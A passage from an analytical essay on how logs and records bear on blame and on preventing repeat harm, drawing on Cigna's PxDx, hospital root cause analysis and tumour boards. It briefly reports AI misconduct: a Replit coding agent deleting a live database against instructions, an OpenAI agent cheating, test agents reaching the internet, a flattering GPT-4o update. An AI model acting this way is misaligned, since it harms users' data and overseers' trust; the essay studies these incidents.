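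One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Plant managers had also known for weeks that the pipe where the trouble began kept clogging. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and Elish notes that even the presidential commission, which criticised the wider system, stressed human failures over equipment failures.

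A log of the operators' actions would have shown exactly when they shut off the pumps, but not the managers' decision to keep the reactor running or the designers' decision to leave out the indicator. Automatic records tend to cover operators in more detail than the people who set their working conditions, so these records can strengthen the impression that the operators caused the accident.

Elish's article opens with a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Data from the car showed it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly identified her. Other records showed the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looking down. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors.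 Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job. The records supported criticism of both her and Uber, but only she faced criminal charges. An experiment suggests that this pattern extends beyond prosecutors. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had erred.

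A logged action can look worse without its context. In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake herself. The electronic drug cabinet's log showed that she had used the override function to withdraw the drug. She told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. If so, the override alone would not set her apart from her colleagues, although she had also missed a warning on the vial's cap.

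According to Paradiso, federal inspectors found many failings in the hospital's systems, and the hospital had not reported the death as it should have. Vaught lost her job and her licence. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital's representatives did not explain its failings to the jury.

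### Doctors who signed denials in about a second

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of an AI output before it takes effect. The best-known dispute about rapid sign-offs concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. PxDx checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, a Cigna doctor signs off the refusal to pay. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the dispute raises the same questions about responsibility as one involving a more advanced system.

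Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once.

These figures can support a case against the doctors. They put their names to letters telling patients that their care was not medically necessary, and former employees said they did this without seeing any patient records. One patient, himself a physician, received such a letter about a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna rejected his first appeal but eventually paid, after an outside reviewer found the test justified. A record of how fast each doctor clicked cannot show whether the doctor trusted the list, which in Marx's terms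 may have been at-risk behaviour, or knew that it often led to refusals of justified tests, which was reckless.

The same figures can support a case against Cigna. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending even one minute on each would have taken more than 2,000 hours, about six times what a full-time employee works in that period. Nobody could have reviewed that many claims carefully, and Cigna knew the volume because it sent its doctors monthly scorecards. The problem also wasn't limited to one doctor, since two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in the same two months.

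The strongest evidence about Cigna's intentions came from outside the sign-off records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the PxDx system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Another former official said the team thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Muney defended PxDx as a way to refuse unnecessary care cheaply. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. In 2014, its staff estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that patients might pay more themselves, and Cigna added the test.

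*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, who says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. The article reports that she checked medical records and studies when reviewing claims that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. She found mistakes such as the wrong body part, and in one case a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Day also alleges that Cigna used review speed to decide raises and bonuses, while Cigna says it did not use the speed scores to track individual doctors.

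Her account complicates the substitution test. She worked more carefully than many of her colleagues, which suggests that they had a choice, but she says that doing so put her job at risk. If she is right, logging how doctors spent their time discouraged the careful reviews that their sign-offs were supposed to represent.

Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which contains statements from both sides of the lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered care, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before signing off. The patients suing Cigna call the sign-offs "superficial rubber-stamping".

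The lawsuit is against Cigna, not the individual doctors. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, partly by arguing that doctors had made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording does not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide how the doctors had worked. But by his reasoning, a named sign-off does not prove that the named person made the decision.

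Cigna's records helped it in another part of the ruling. A Cigna medical officer said that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter. Cigna had no such letters for three of the six patients, so they could not pursue their claims about PxDx. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this. The missing letters are only as convincing as Cigna's assurance that every PxDx refusal produces one. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits.

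The rest of the case is unresolved. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in a similar position. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

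### Whether just-culture programmes work

Just-culture programmes might protect the person who signed off, even if logs tend to expose them. Staff surveys suggest that American hospitals are still far from providing that protection. Paradiso reports results from 191,977 workers at 320 hospitals, published in 2021 by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. More than 45% felt that their mistakes were held against them, and 49% felt that when they reported an event, the hospital wrote up the person and not the problem. More than 59% worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel file. The agency's surveys had shown only small gains since 2011, and all the surveys predated Vaught's conviction.

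These surveys cover hospitals with and without just-culture programmes, so they do not test the programmes directly. Marc Edwards (2018) compared the two groups in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*. Most of the hospitals he surveyed had adopted just culture, but he found no clear link between adoption and better measured performance. The programmes could still have an effect, since a hospital can adopt the language of just culture and go on punishing people as before.

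More encouragingly, Kaur and colleagues (2019) reported that staff suspensions fell and incident reports increased after Mersey Care, an English health trust, adopted Dekker's restorative approach. But Dekker was one of the researchers. They also compared the trust only with its own past, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

The clearest effect on reporting comes from aviation. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents presumably did not rise that much, so most must have gone unreported before the law. More reports give an organisation more chances to prevent harm, but they are not evidence that harm has fallen. There is fairly good evidence that legal protection can increase reporting, but only weak evidence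 that just-culture programmes in hospitals build trust or prevent injuries.

### Aviation's limits on the use of recordings

Aviation also limits how people can use crash recordings. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and countries should keep any proceedings to apportion blame or liability separate from the investigation.

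Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and some other records outside the investigation. A country can still release them if a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to this and future investigations. The strictest protection covers what people said, not raw readings such as speed and altitude. American law has similar limits. Lawyers cannot use the federal investigators' report as evidence in a suit for damages, and a court can order the release of a cockpit voice recording only if a fair trial requires it.

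These limits exist because people say less when they expect their words to be used against them. In the sepsis case, this supports protecting the nurse's account of why the alert seemed unimportant, while leaving the tool's scores available to the family. A hospital could also promise not to discipline nurses over logged dismissals unless the dismissals were reckless. The argument gives much less support to a vendor that wants to hide its test results, because those results are not a candid account from an employee who fears punishment.

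Developers who penalise an AI agent for what appears in its reasoning trace may lose evidence that investigators need, as OpenAI's experiment with a cheating agent showed. Airlines run the same risk when they punish pilots for honest reports.

The main objection is that these limits can deny victims an answer. A family may want to know whether someone was reckless, and the best evidence may be in a protected interview. Peerally and colleagues reply that investigators in other high-risk industries do not set out to assign blame, but culpability can still be established later. They want clear rules on when investigators must refer a case to regulators or courts, which can then gather their own evidence.

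This answer works better in aviation than in hospitals. After a major crash, investigators usually publish a detailed report, so the family learns what happened even if it cannot use every recording in court. After a death in an American hospital, peer-review privilege may keep the analysis secret. If a hospital copied aviation's protection for staff without also publishing its findings, the family would have the log but no explanation of it.

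## Whether investigating causes prevents the next harm

American hospitals can keep their reviews of a death confidential partly because lawmakers expect candid reviews to prevent further deaths. The second half of the fifth premise similarly holds that a clearer record of what went wrong leads to fewer repeats. Hospitals are a good place to test this idea because they have reconstructed serious incidents for decades and researchers have studied what followed.

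### How a hospital looks for causes

The usual method is root cause analysis (RCA), a structured investigation after an incident that looks for contributing causes and recommends changes. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide on the American government's patient safety website, explains that hospitals took the method from industry. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it after the most serious incidents since 1997. After the sepsis death, an RCA would go roughly as follows:

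1. The hospital appoints a team of managers, doctors and nurses, who typically have 45 days to finish in the United States.
2. The team reconstructs events from records and interviews. The sepsis tool's log would be one of its main sources.
3. The team identifies active errors, which are mistakes at the point where people deal with the patient or the equipment. The nurse may have skipped a round of observations, for example.
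4. It then looks for latent errors, the hidden conditions that made those mistakes more likely or more harmful. A threshold that suits most patients but not those recovering from surgery would be one.
5. The team writes an action plan to remove the latent errors.
6. The hospital carries out the plan and, ideally, checks whether it worked.

PSNet describes a case in which root cause analysis worked well. A patient underwent a heart procedure intended for someone with a similar name. Investigators found 17 separate errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number, and the hospital made a series of changes to its systems. A traditional inquiry might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form.

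A log helps mainly with the second step and somewhat with the third. Whether it prevents the next harm also depends on the later steps.

### Strong and weak actions

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, ranks the actions a root cause analysis (RCA) can recommend by strength. Strong actions change the system so that safety depends less on what people remember, while weak ones try to change people's behaviour. The sepsis examples are hypothetical.

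| Strength | Typical actions | Example from the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Redesigning equipment, simplifying a process, making an error physically or technically impossible | The record system won't let a nurse finish a round until every surgical patient has new observations |
| Medium | Changing software, adding staff, introducing checklists | The tool uses a lower alert threshold after surgery |
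| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, new written procedures | A memo reminds nurses that the tool can miss sepsis after surgery |

Hospitals mostly recommend weak actions after investigating serious incidents. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, examined all 214 root cause analysis reports on serious incidents over two years at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes. They rated 2% of the 760 recommendations as strong, 15% as medium and 82% as weak. Training and education made up 61%.

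*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern across 11 studies from six countries, including the Hong Kong study. Of 4,579 recommendations, about 5% were strong, 20% medium and 46% weak. The rest did not fit the ranking, often because they were too vague. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), which covered 300 investigations, found a better balance, with 51% of recommendations rated medium and 43% weak, but still only 6% strong.

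These percentages are indirect evidence about prevention. Lea and colleagues note that such rankings come largely from other industries and that few studies have tested them in health care. A training session could work well in some cases, and a redesign could fail. To find out whether RCAs prevent harm, researchers have to count the harmful events that occur afterwards.

### Whether the same harm happens again

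In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed American teaching hospital conducted between 2001 and 2008. Teams proposed solutions in 106 of them. The abstract lists 731 solutions, but the text gives 499, which matches the reported average of 4.7 per investigation and is the total that Lea and colleagues use. The most common types were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%).

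During those eight years, the hospital repeatedly left objects inside surgical patients, operated on the wrong part of the body and made medication errors. It investigated every case of a retained object, but more followed. In one case involving a surgical sponge, the team concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence". It blamed human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at two meetings.

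The RCAs may still have helped. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so some errors would probably recur even if the investigations had made them rarer. Kellogg and colleagues also had no similar hospital without RCAs to compare it with.

Other evidence suggests that similar incidents often recur. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals. Among those who had reported an incident, 60% had noticed similar incidents happen again and only 33% thought the main problem had been solved. In another survey, reported in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024), most of the Dutch hospital executives who responded also said their most serious kinds of incident recurred.

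Reviews of the research on root cause analysis (RCA) reach conflicting conclusions. Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety*, found 21 relevant studies, of which only two could to some extent link RCA to safer care. They concluded that RCA is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place. The other 19 studies are not all evidence that RCA fails, because a study that never measured later harm could not have found an improvement.

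By contrast, *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies from Veterans Affairs hospitals, all of which reported improvements after the hospitals acted on recommendations from root cause analysis (RCA). PSNet also cites a 2013 study in which Veterans Affairs facilities that did fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of harm than those that did more. This is the best evidence that RCA can work. Veterans Affairs has a national safety centre and its own RCA process, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) recommends as one of the better ones.

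But the ten studies were retrospective and measured success in different ways. Hospitals also tend to act after an unusually bad period, so their numbers would often improve anyway. Suppose a hospital leaves an object inside a patient twice a year on average and introduces changes after a year with five cases. The next year will bring two cases on average, a 60% fall, even if the changes do nothing. The 2013 comparison has a different weakness, since a well-run hospital may investigate more and also harm fewer patients for other reasons.

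A real improvement is also hard to detect when events are rare. If a new scanner halves the rate at one of these hospitals, the expected number of cases over five years falls from ten to five. But a hospital that changed nothing would still have five or fewer cases in about 7% of five-year periods. A single hospital could therefore adopt an excellent fix and be unable to confirm for years that it worked.

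Repeat incidents are also hard to count because staff report only a minority of incidents. If an investigation encourages them to report more, the recorded number can rise while actual harm falls. None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed gave comprehensive figures on recurrence. Automatic logs could help because they record events whether or not anyone reports them.

The evidence suggests that root cause analysis (RCA) can prevent some harms from recurring in organisations that support it well, but that ordinary RCAs often lead to actions that are unlikely to do so. It does not provide a reliable estimate of how much harm RCAs prevent.

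### Where the process breaks down

A cataract operation described by Peerally and colleagues shows why accurate reconstruction may not be enough to prevent the next harm. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens, then replaced it safely. The investigators found that the surgeon and an assistant had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

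The investigators already knew how the first error had happened, so a time-stamped log of every lens that entered the room would have added little. The hospital might have done more good by allowing only one lens into the room or using a scanner to match each lens to the patient.

Suppose a team finds the important causes in 80% of investigations, 20% of those findings lead to an action that would prevent a repeat, and the hospital carries out 60% of those actions. The first two figures are invented, but the third is within the 45% to 70% range that Peerally and colleagues report for recommendations in general.

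1. The share of investigations that prevent a repeat is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 10%.
2. A perfect log that raised the first figure to 100% would increase this share to 12%.
3. Doubling the share of findings that lead to an effective action, from 20% to 40%, would increase it to about 19%.

A better log could also improve the second figure if investigators choose weak actions because they don't understand the causes. The Hong Kong reports give this some support. Kwok and colleagues found that 46% of the recorded causes concerned staff behaviour, and the most common single cause was a "violation" of policy. Many of the staff involved had forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation, and the investigators had not asked why. But a log of missed steps would probably have led them to the same conclusion. They needed to ask about workload and equipment, and the paper notes that the hospital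 authority had last organised central training in root cause analysis in 2009.

Peerally and colleagues identify eight problems with RCA in health care. The table considers how far a better log could help with each.

| Problem | What a better log could do |
|---|---|
| The name implies that there is one root cause | Little, and a neat timeline could make this worse |
| Investigations vary in quality | Provide an accurate sequence of events, but not skill in interviewing or analysis |
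| Deadlines and internal politics shape reports | Save time and make some facts harder to leave out |
| Hospitals choose weak actions or fail to carry them out | Help measure whether a change worked, but not choose or pay for it |
| Staff hear little about the findings | Provide examples, if someone shares them |
| Investigators study incidents one at a time | Allow them to compare many similar cases |
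| People are confused about the role of blame | Little, since this depends on hospital policy and the law |
| Some of those responsible are outside the hospital | Reveal a supplier's part, but not give the hospital power over the supplier |

Investigators tend to study incidents one at a time, and logs would help most with this problem. Health workers quoted in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) said past reviews were useful for writing recommendations, but they had no easy way to search for those reviews and relied on personal contacts. AI logs in a common format would be much easier to search and compare.

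Peerally and colleagues warn that timelines encourage investigators to tell a simple story in which one event leads to the next. Because an AI log is already a timeline, a team that starts from the sepsis log may concentrate on the hours before the nurse's call and pay less attention to the decision months earlier to accept a threshold of 25%.

An investigation may find a cause that the hospital can't fix itself, and this problem matters more with AI than with most equipment. If the team concludes that the vendor's model underestimates risk after surgery, the hospital usually can't retrain the model. It can change the threshold, stop using the tool, ask the vendor for a correction, or warn its nurses, which is the easiest option but the least effective.

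### England's replacement for root cause analysis

England's National Health Service (NHS) has largely given up on root cause analysis (RCA). From 2010, its Serious Incident Framework set national rules for investigating the most serious incidents, typically by RCA, and gave internal investigations a deadline of 60 working days. For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 staff at six NHS organisations about how this had worked. Managers and regulators tracked whether reports were on time, so staff concentrated on finishing them. One interviewee said the focus was "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else", green being the colour for a completed task.

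The 2022 replacement, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, drops the separate category of serious incidents and lets hospitals decide which incidents to investigate in depth, with some exceptions. They must still investigate a death if problems in care more likely than not caused it. The framework keeps these investigations separate from any inquiry into blame.

NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) says root cause analysis was abandoned because it encouraged simple chains of cause and effect and had not delivered the expected benefits. Investigators now examine how people, tasks, technology, surroundings and the wider organisation affect each other. If a hospital already understands a type of incident and is working on its causes, the guide advises it to focus on improvement instead of investigating again.

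It is less clear that the new approach produces better actions. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven root cause analysis (RCA) reports with seven reports written under the new framework at one English mental health organisation. The new reports were much better at involving patients, families and staff, and took a wider view of causes. But 89% of their recommendations were in the weakest category, which includes training and policy updates, compared with 82% for the RCA reports.

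That difference is too small to show that the new approach made recommendations weaker, given only 14 reports about different kinds of incident. The new reports also made far more recommendations, about 19 each compared with eight in the RCA reports. Of these, 15 in total were above the weakest category, compared with ten in the RCA reports. The study did not measure whether either set of recommendations reduced harm.

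For *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (2025), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the English health service, interviewed its own investigators and teachers about the change. They said that health workers welcomed the move away from blame, but that many lacked the skills or support to use the new methods. By July 2025, almost 22,000 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and about 6,600 had completed it. Some investigators still relied on written statements instead of interviewing those involved, because they were short of time. A detailed AI log could make this more tempting, because they could write a convincing account of events without speaking to anyone.

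Senior health leaders interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* (2026) had similar doubts about investigations in general. Several described the same problems returning, and one said, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference."

### Why software might be different

Defenders of AI logs can reply that these failures mostly involve people and paper records. A hospital sees few cases of each kind, and its main remedy is to ask busy staff to behave differently. An AI vendor can combine logs from thousands of cases and send a correction to every copy of its software.

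With pooled records, the vendor of a sepsis prediction tool could discover a pattern of missed cases that no single hospital's root cause analysis team would see. It could also test a remedy before using it. For example, it could apply an alert threshold of 15% to last year's scores and count how many missed cases the tool would have caught and how many extra false alarms it would have raised. A hospital can't test better nurse training on last year's cases in this way. It also has to repeat the training for every new nurse, whereas a correction to the tool would last.

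However, the vendor would need the hospitals' records to know which patients became septic, because the tool's log doesn't contain that information. The vendor would also need permission to combine the data. A change to the threshold might not suit every hospital. For example, the four American health systems that used the same Epic model would have needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

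A correction can also create a new danger, which Peerally and colleagues call risk migration. Lowering the alert threshold of a sepsis tool would catch more cases, but the extra false alarms might lead nurses to ignore the tool. The system that sends a correction to every copy can also send a defect, as happened when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Some changes to an AI system would not count as strong actions under the Veterans Affairs ranking. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Adding another instruction would be much like reminding staff. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would be closer to a strong action, because it would work even if the agent ignored or misread its instructions.

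The comparison with staff is imperfect, because instructions sometimes work better on models than reminders do on people. One instruction was fully effective in Anthropic's reruns of Claude Opus 4.7, but that result applies to one model in one situation. A developer would have to test the instruction again with the next version.

### Evidence from repeated AI failures

The Replit case comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents between 2022 and September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged reports of the same event. A second reviewer checked every record. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge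 as a conflict of interest.

The registry separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations of what could happen. Of its 92 safety failures in which no attacker supplied the trigger, 87 caused real harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. So similar failures have occurred in separate systems, although the registry can't show whether the later developers knew about the earlier cases.

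The registry also can't show whether AI failures are becoming rarer, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without failing. If the number of recorded deletions doubles while the use of agents grows tenfold, the rate has fallen by 80%. The registry would show only the doubling, and even that might be due to more press coverage.

The effect of safeguards is equally hard to judge. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not show whether a safeguard held or failed. Public reports rarely cover safeguards that worked. How much access the agent had to its tools is unknown in every record. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or how well controls work. The registry collects published accounts, not the pooled activity logs that defenders of logs have in mind.

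Kumar and colleagues propose a more modest use, finding gaps in safety tests. They examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads. None covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, as in the 92 safety failures, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a live database during routine work.

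Detailed logs could make this kind of learning more effective. A developer with the full record of the Replit incident could recreate the situation up to the deletion and run each new version of the agent through it many times before release. A developer with only a public report that mentions the deletion could build a rougher version of this test, but not an exact reconstruction.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests supports both sides. The company could search a huge number of past test runs for similar incidents, and no hospital could review its past care on that scale. But transcripts of the early incidents existed when the later ones happened, and nobody had used them to close the internet connection. The logs could help prevent further incidents only after someone searched them and could act on the results.

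A vendor could test the defenders' reply directly if it released a correction for the sepsis tool and hospitals installed it on different dates. It could compare missed cases per 1,000 surgical patients before and after each installation, using hospitals that had not yet installed the correction as a comparison. It would also have to count false alarms and deaths, in case the correction reduced missed cases but increased other harms. Logs from all the hospitals, linked to patients' diagnoses, would provide counts of both successes and failures, which the public registry lacks.

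## How committee decisions compare

The sixth premise of the argument for logs is that they are better than the records committees leave, which could be true even though logs have many gaps. Testing it requires committees whose records researchers have examined, such as hospitals' tumour boards. At these regular meetings, surgeons, cancer specialists, radiologists and pathologists discuss patients with cancer and recommend treatment. Like the sepsis tool, a tumour board gives advice that other people act on, and a mistake can be fatal.

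### What tumour boards write down

In *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Documentation*, Riner, Alobuia and colleagues (2026) audited the records of 991 patients discussed by six tumor boards at an Ohio cancer centre in the first half of 2024. Only 512 of them (51.7%) had a separate note of the discussion in their medical record. Nearly all of these notes (99.2%) gave the board's recommendation, but only 58.0% listed the information the board had reviewed, 29.3% the specialties of those present, and 11.3% the question the board had to answer. Only 150 of the 991 patients (15%) therefore had a note showing which specialties took part. The audit did not measure how often members disagreed or whether the notes mentioned disagreements.

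The gaps are somewhat smaller than the figures suggest. The audit did not count doctors' other notes, which sometimes mentioned a board's advice. The breast cancer board kept its records in a separate database, so only 5.5% of its patients had a note in the medical record. But a family that obtained the medical record would not have found the board's reasons there, just as it might not find the sepsis tool's scores if the hospital kept them in a technical file.

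The colorectal board had a note for 97.0% of its patients, which shows that a committee can document nearly every case. It used a standard template based on guidance from an accreditation programme. It also had an administrator, but so did three of the other boards, so having an administrator does not by itself explain the difference between boards. One board's results are not enough to prove that templates work.

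Committees outside Ohio also keep incomplete records. *Multidisciplinary cancer care in Spain, or when the function creates the organ* reports that teams had no common form for minutes and often had not decided who should write them. In India, 63.5% of the tumour boards in *Profiling of tumour board characteristics and functioning for cancer care* relied mainly on paper records, which make it hard to find patterns across many cases.

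Minutes also rarely show how much thought a case received. The German study *In Absentia* observed 15 cancer meetings, which averaged 14 doctors and 4.5 minutes per patient. At one, four doctors went through 55 prostate cancer patients in 15 minutes, or about 16 seconds each. Some routine cases may need no more time than that. But if one of the 55 later came to harm, minutes recording the case as "discussed by the board" would be as misleading as a sign-off from a Cigna doctor who had not opened the file. A time-stamped log would at least show how long the doctors spent on that patient.

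### Who answers for a recommendation

In 2006, Sidhom and Poulsen examined the legal side of group decisions in cancer care. *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?* cites their point that these meetings are not strict democracies in which the majority decides, and urges members to speak up wherever their expertise is relevant. On this view, a radiologist who notices that a scan contradicts the plan cannot simply defer to the other 13 people at the meeting.

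Gardner and Wang, in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, apply a similar principle to Australia. Team members share responsibility for a recommendation within their own expertise, and a harmed patient could sue them for negligence. Unless the minutes record a member's dissent or abstention, a lawyer could argue that the member supported the plan. Gardner and Wang therefore advise members to check the minutes and to abstain on questions outside their field.

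They base this partly on cases about doctors who advised a colleague. In *Albrighton v Royal Prince Alfred Hospital* (1980), a surgeon in New South Wales asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion on a patient with a spinal condition. The neurosurgeon put off seeing her, and she was paraplegic by the time he did. The court held that he had owed her a duty of care because he knew that her safety depended partly on his advice. A member of a tumour board who never meets the patient is in a similar position. But Gardner and Wang say that courts have not conclusively tested the liability of team members, and according to *Medicolegal Considerations in Multidisciplinary Cancer Care*, members may not know their legal obligations.

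If silence counts as agreement, the attendance list is important evidence, but most of the Ohio notes did not even list the specialties present. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer*, which discusses claims against Britain's National Health Service, adds that a team's decision can be undermined if a core member was absent, because the team lacked that person's expertise. A patient's lawyer could use a good attendance list to identify who stayed silent and to show who should have been there.

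Someone who wants compensation may not need to identify individuals. In the Singapore High Court case *2016 SGHC 21*, a patient whose case had gone to a multidisciplinary team sued his surgeon and the National Cancer Centre, not each member of the team. He lost, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 2017. Individual contributions matter more to a professional tribunal, or to a family that wants to know whose judgement was wrong.

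The board's advice also takes effect only if the treating doctor and the patient accept it. In Ohio, they followed it in 88.4% of the cases with a recorded recommendation. The most common reason for not following it was the patient's preference. An investigator therefore has to establish both what the board recommended and what happened after the meeting.

### A majority without a shared reason

Even perfect minutes can leave a group without a clear reason for its decision. Suppose three doctors must decide whether to recommend surgery. They agree that surgery is right only if the tumour is operable and the patient is fit enough, and they vote as follows:

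| Doctor | Is the tumour operable? | Is the patient fit for surgery? | Recommend surgery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's answers are inconsistent even though each doctor's are consistent. A majority considers the tumour operable and a majority considers the patient fit, yet a majority rejects surgery. B and C agree that one of the conditions fails but disagree about which one, so no single reason for the group's decision has majority support.

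This problem is called the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority required does not solve it in general. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual views, give every member equal weight and treat all questions alike. Any such procedure will sometimes produce group judgements that are inconsistent or incomplete.

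Suppose the tumour was operable and the patient fit, and he dies because he did not have surgery. The majority judged both conditions correctly, but the recommendation was wrong. B misjudged his fitness and C misjudged the tumour. If either had judged correctly, the vote would have gone the other way, so both are causally responsible. Minutes that recorded only "surgery not recommended" would not show these mistakes. Minutes that also recorded the group's answer to each question would seem to contain a clerical error, because the majority answered yes to both questions but the recommendation was against surgery. An investigator would need each doctor's answers to know what to ask B and C.

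The board could instead vote only on the two conditions and let the recommendation follow from the results. It would then recommend surgery, although two of its three members think surgery is wrong. Whoever decides how to put the question can therefore determine the treatment, and good minutes would also record how the question was put.

A better solution for a tumour board is to let the relevant expert settle each condition. If B is the anaesthetist and judges the patient unfit, the board advises against surgery for that reason, and B has to justify it. Members no longer have equal weight, but the approach matches Gardner and Wang's view that members are responsible within their own expertise. The paradox is a greater risk for panels whose members vote as equals, such as a hospital committee deciding whether an AI tool is both accurate enough and affordable.

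Several AI models voting on an answer can produce the same result, because the arithmetic does not depend on who votes. Suppose three models each answer "yes" to each of the two questions with probability *p*, and all the answers are independent.

1. The paradox requires one model to answer yes to both questions, which has probability *p*².
2. Another must answer yes and then no, and the third no and then yes. Each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*).
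3. The three patterns can fall to the three models in six ways, so the total probability is 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)².

At *p* = 0.7, this is about 13%. Models trained on similar data may often give the same answers, which would make the paradox rarer but also make the vote a weaker check on mistakes.

The paradox could make an AI log misleading even when the reasoning trace it stores is genuine. Suppose a system takes the majority's answer, no surgery, and stores the trace of one model that gave it. The reason in that trace might be that the patient is unfit, although two of the three models judged him fit. Developers can avoid this by logging every model's answer to every question. This is much easier for them than for a committee, which would have to take and record extra votes.

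### Whether groups make people less careful

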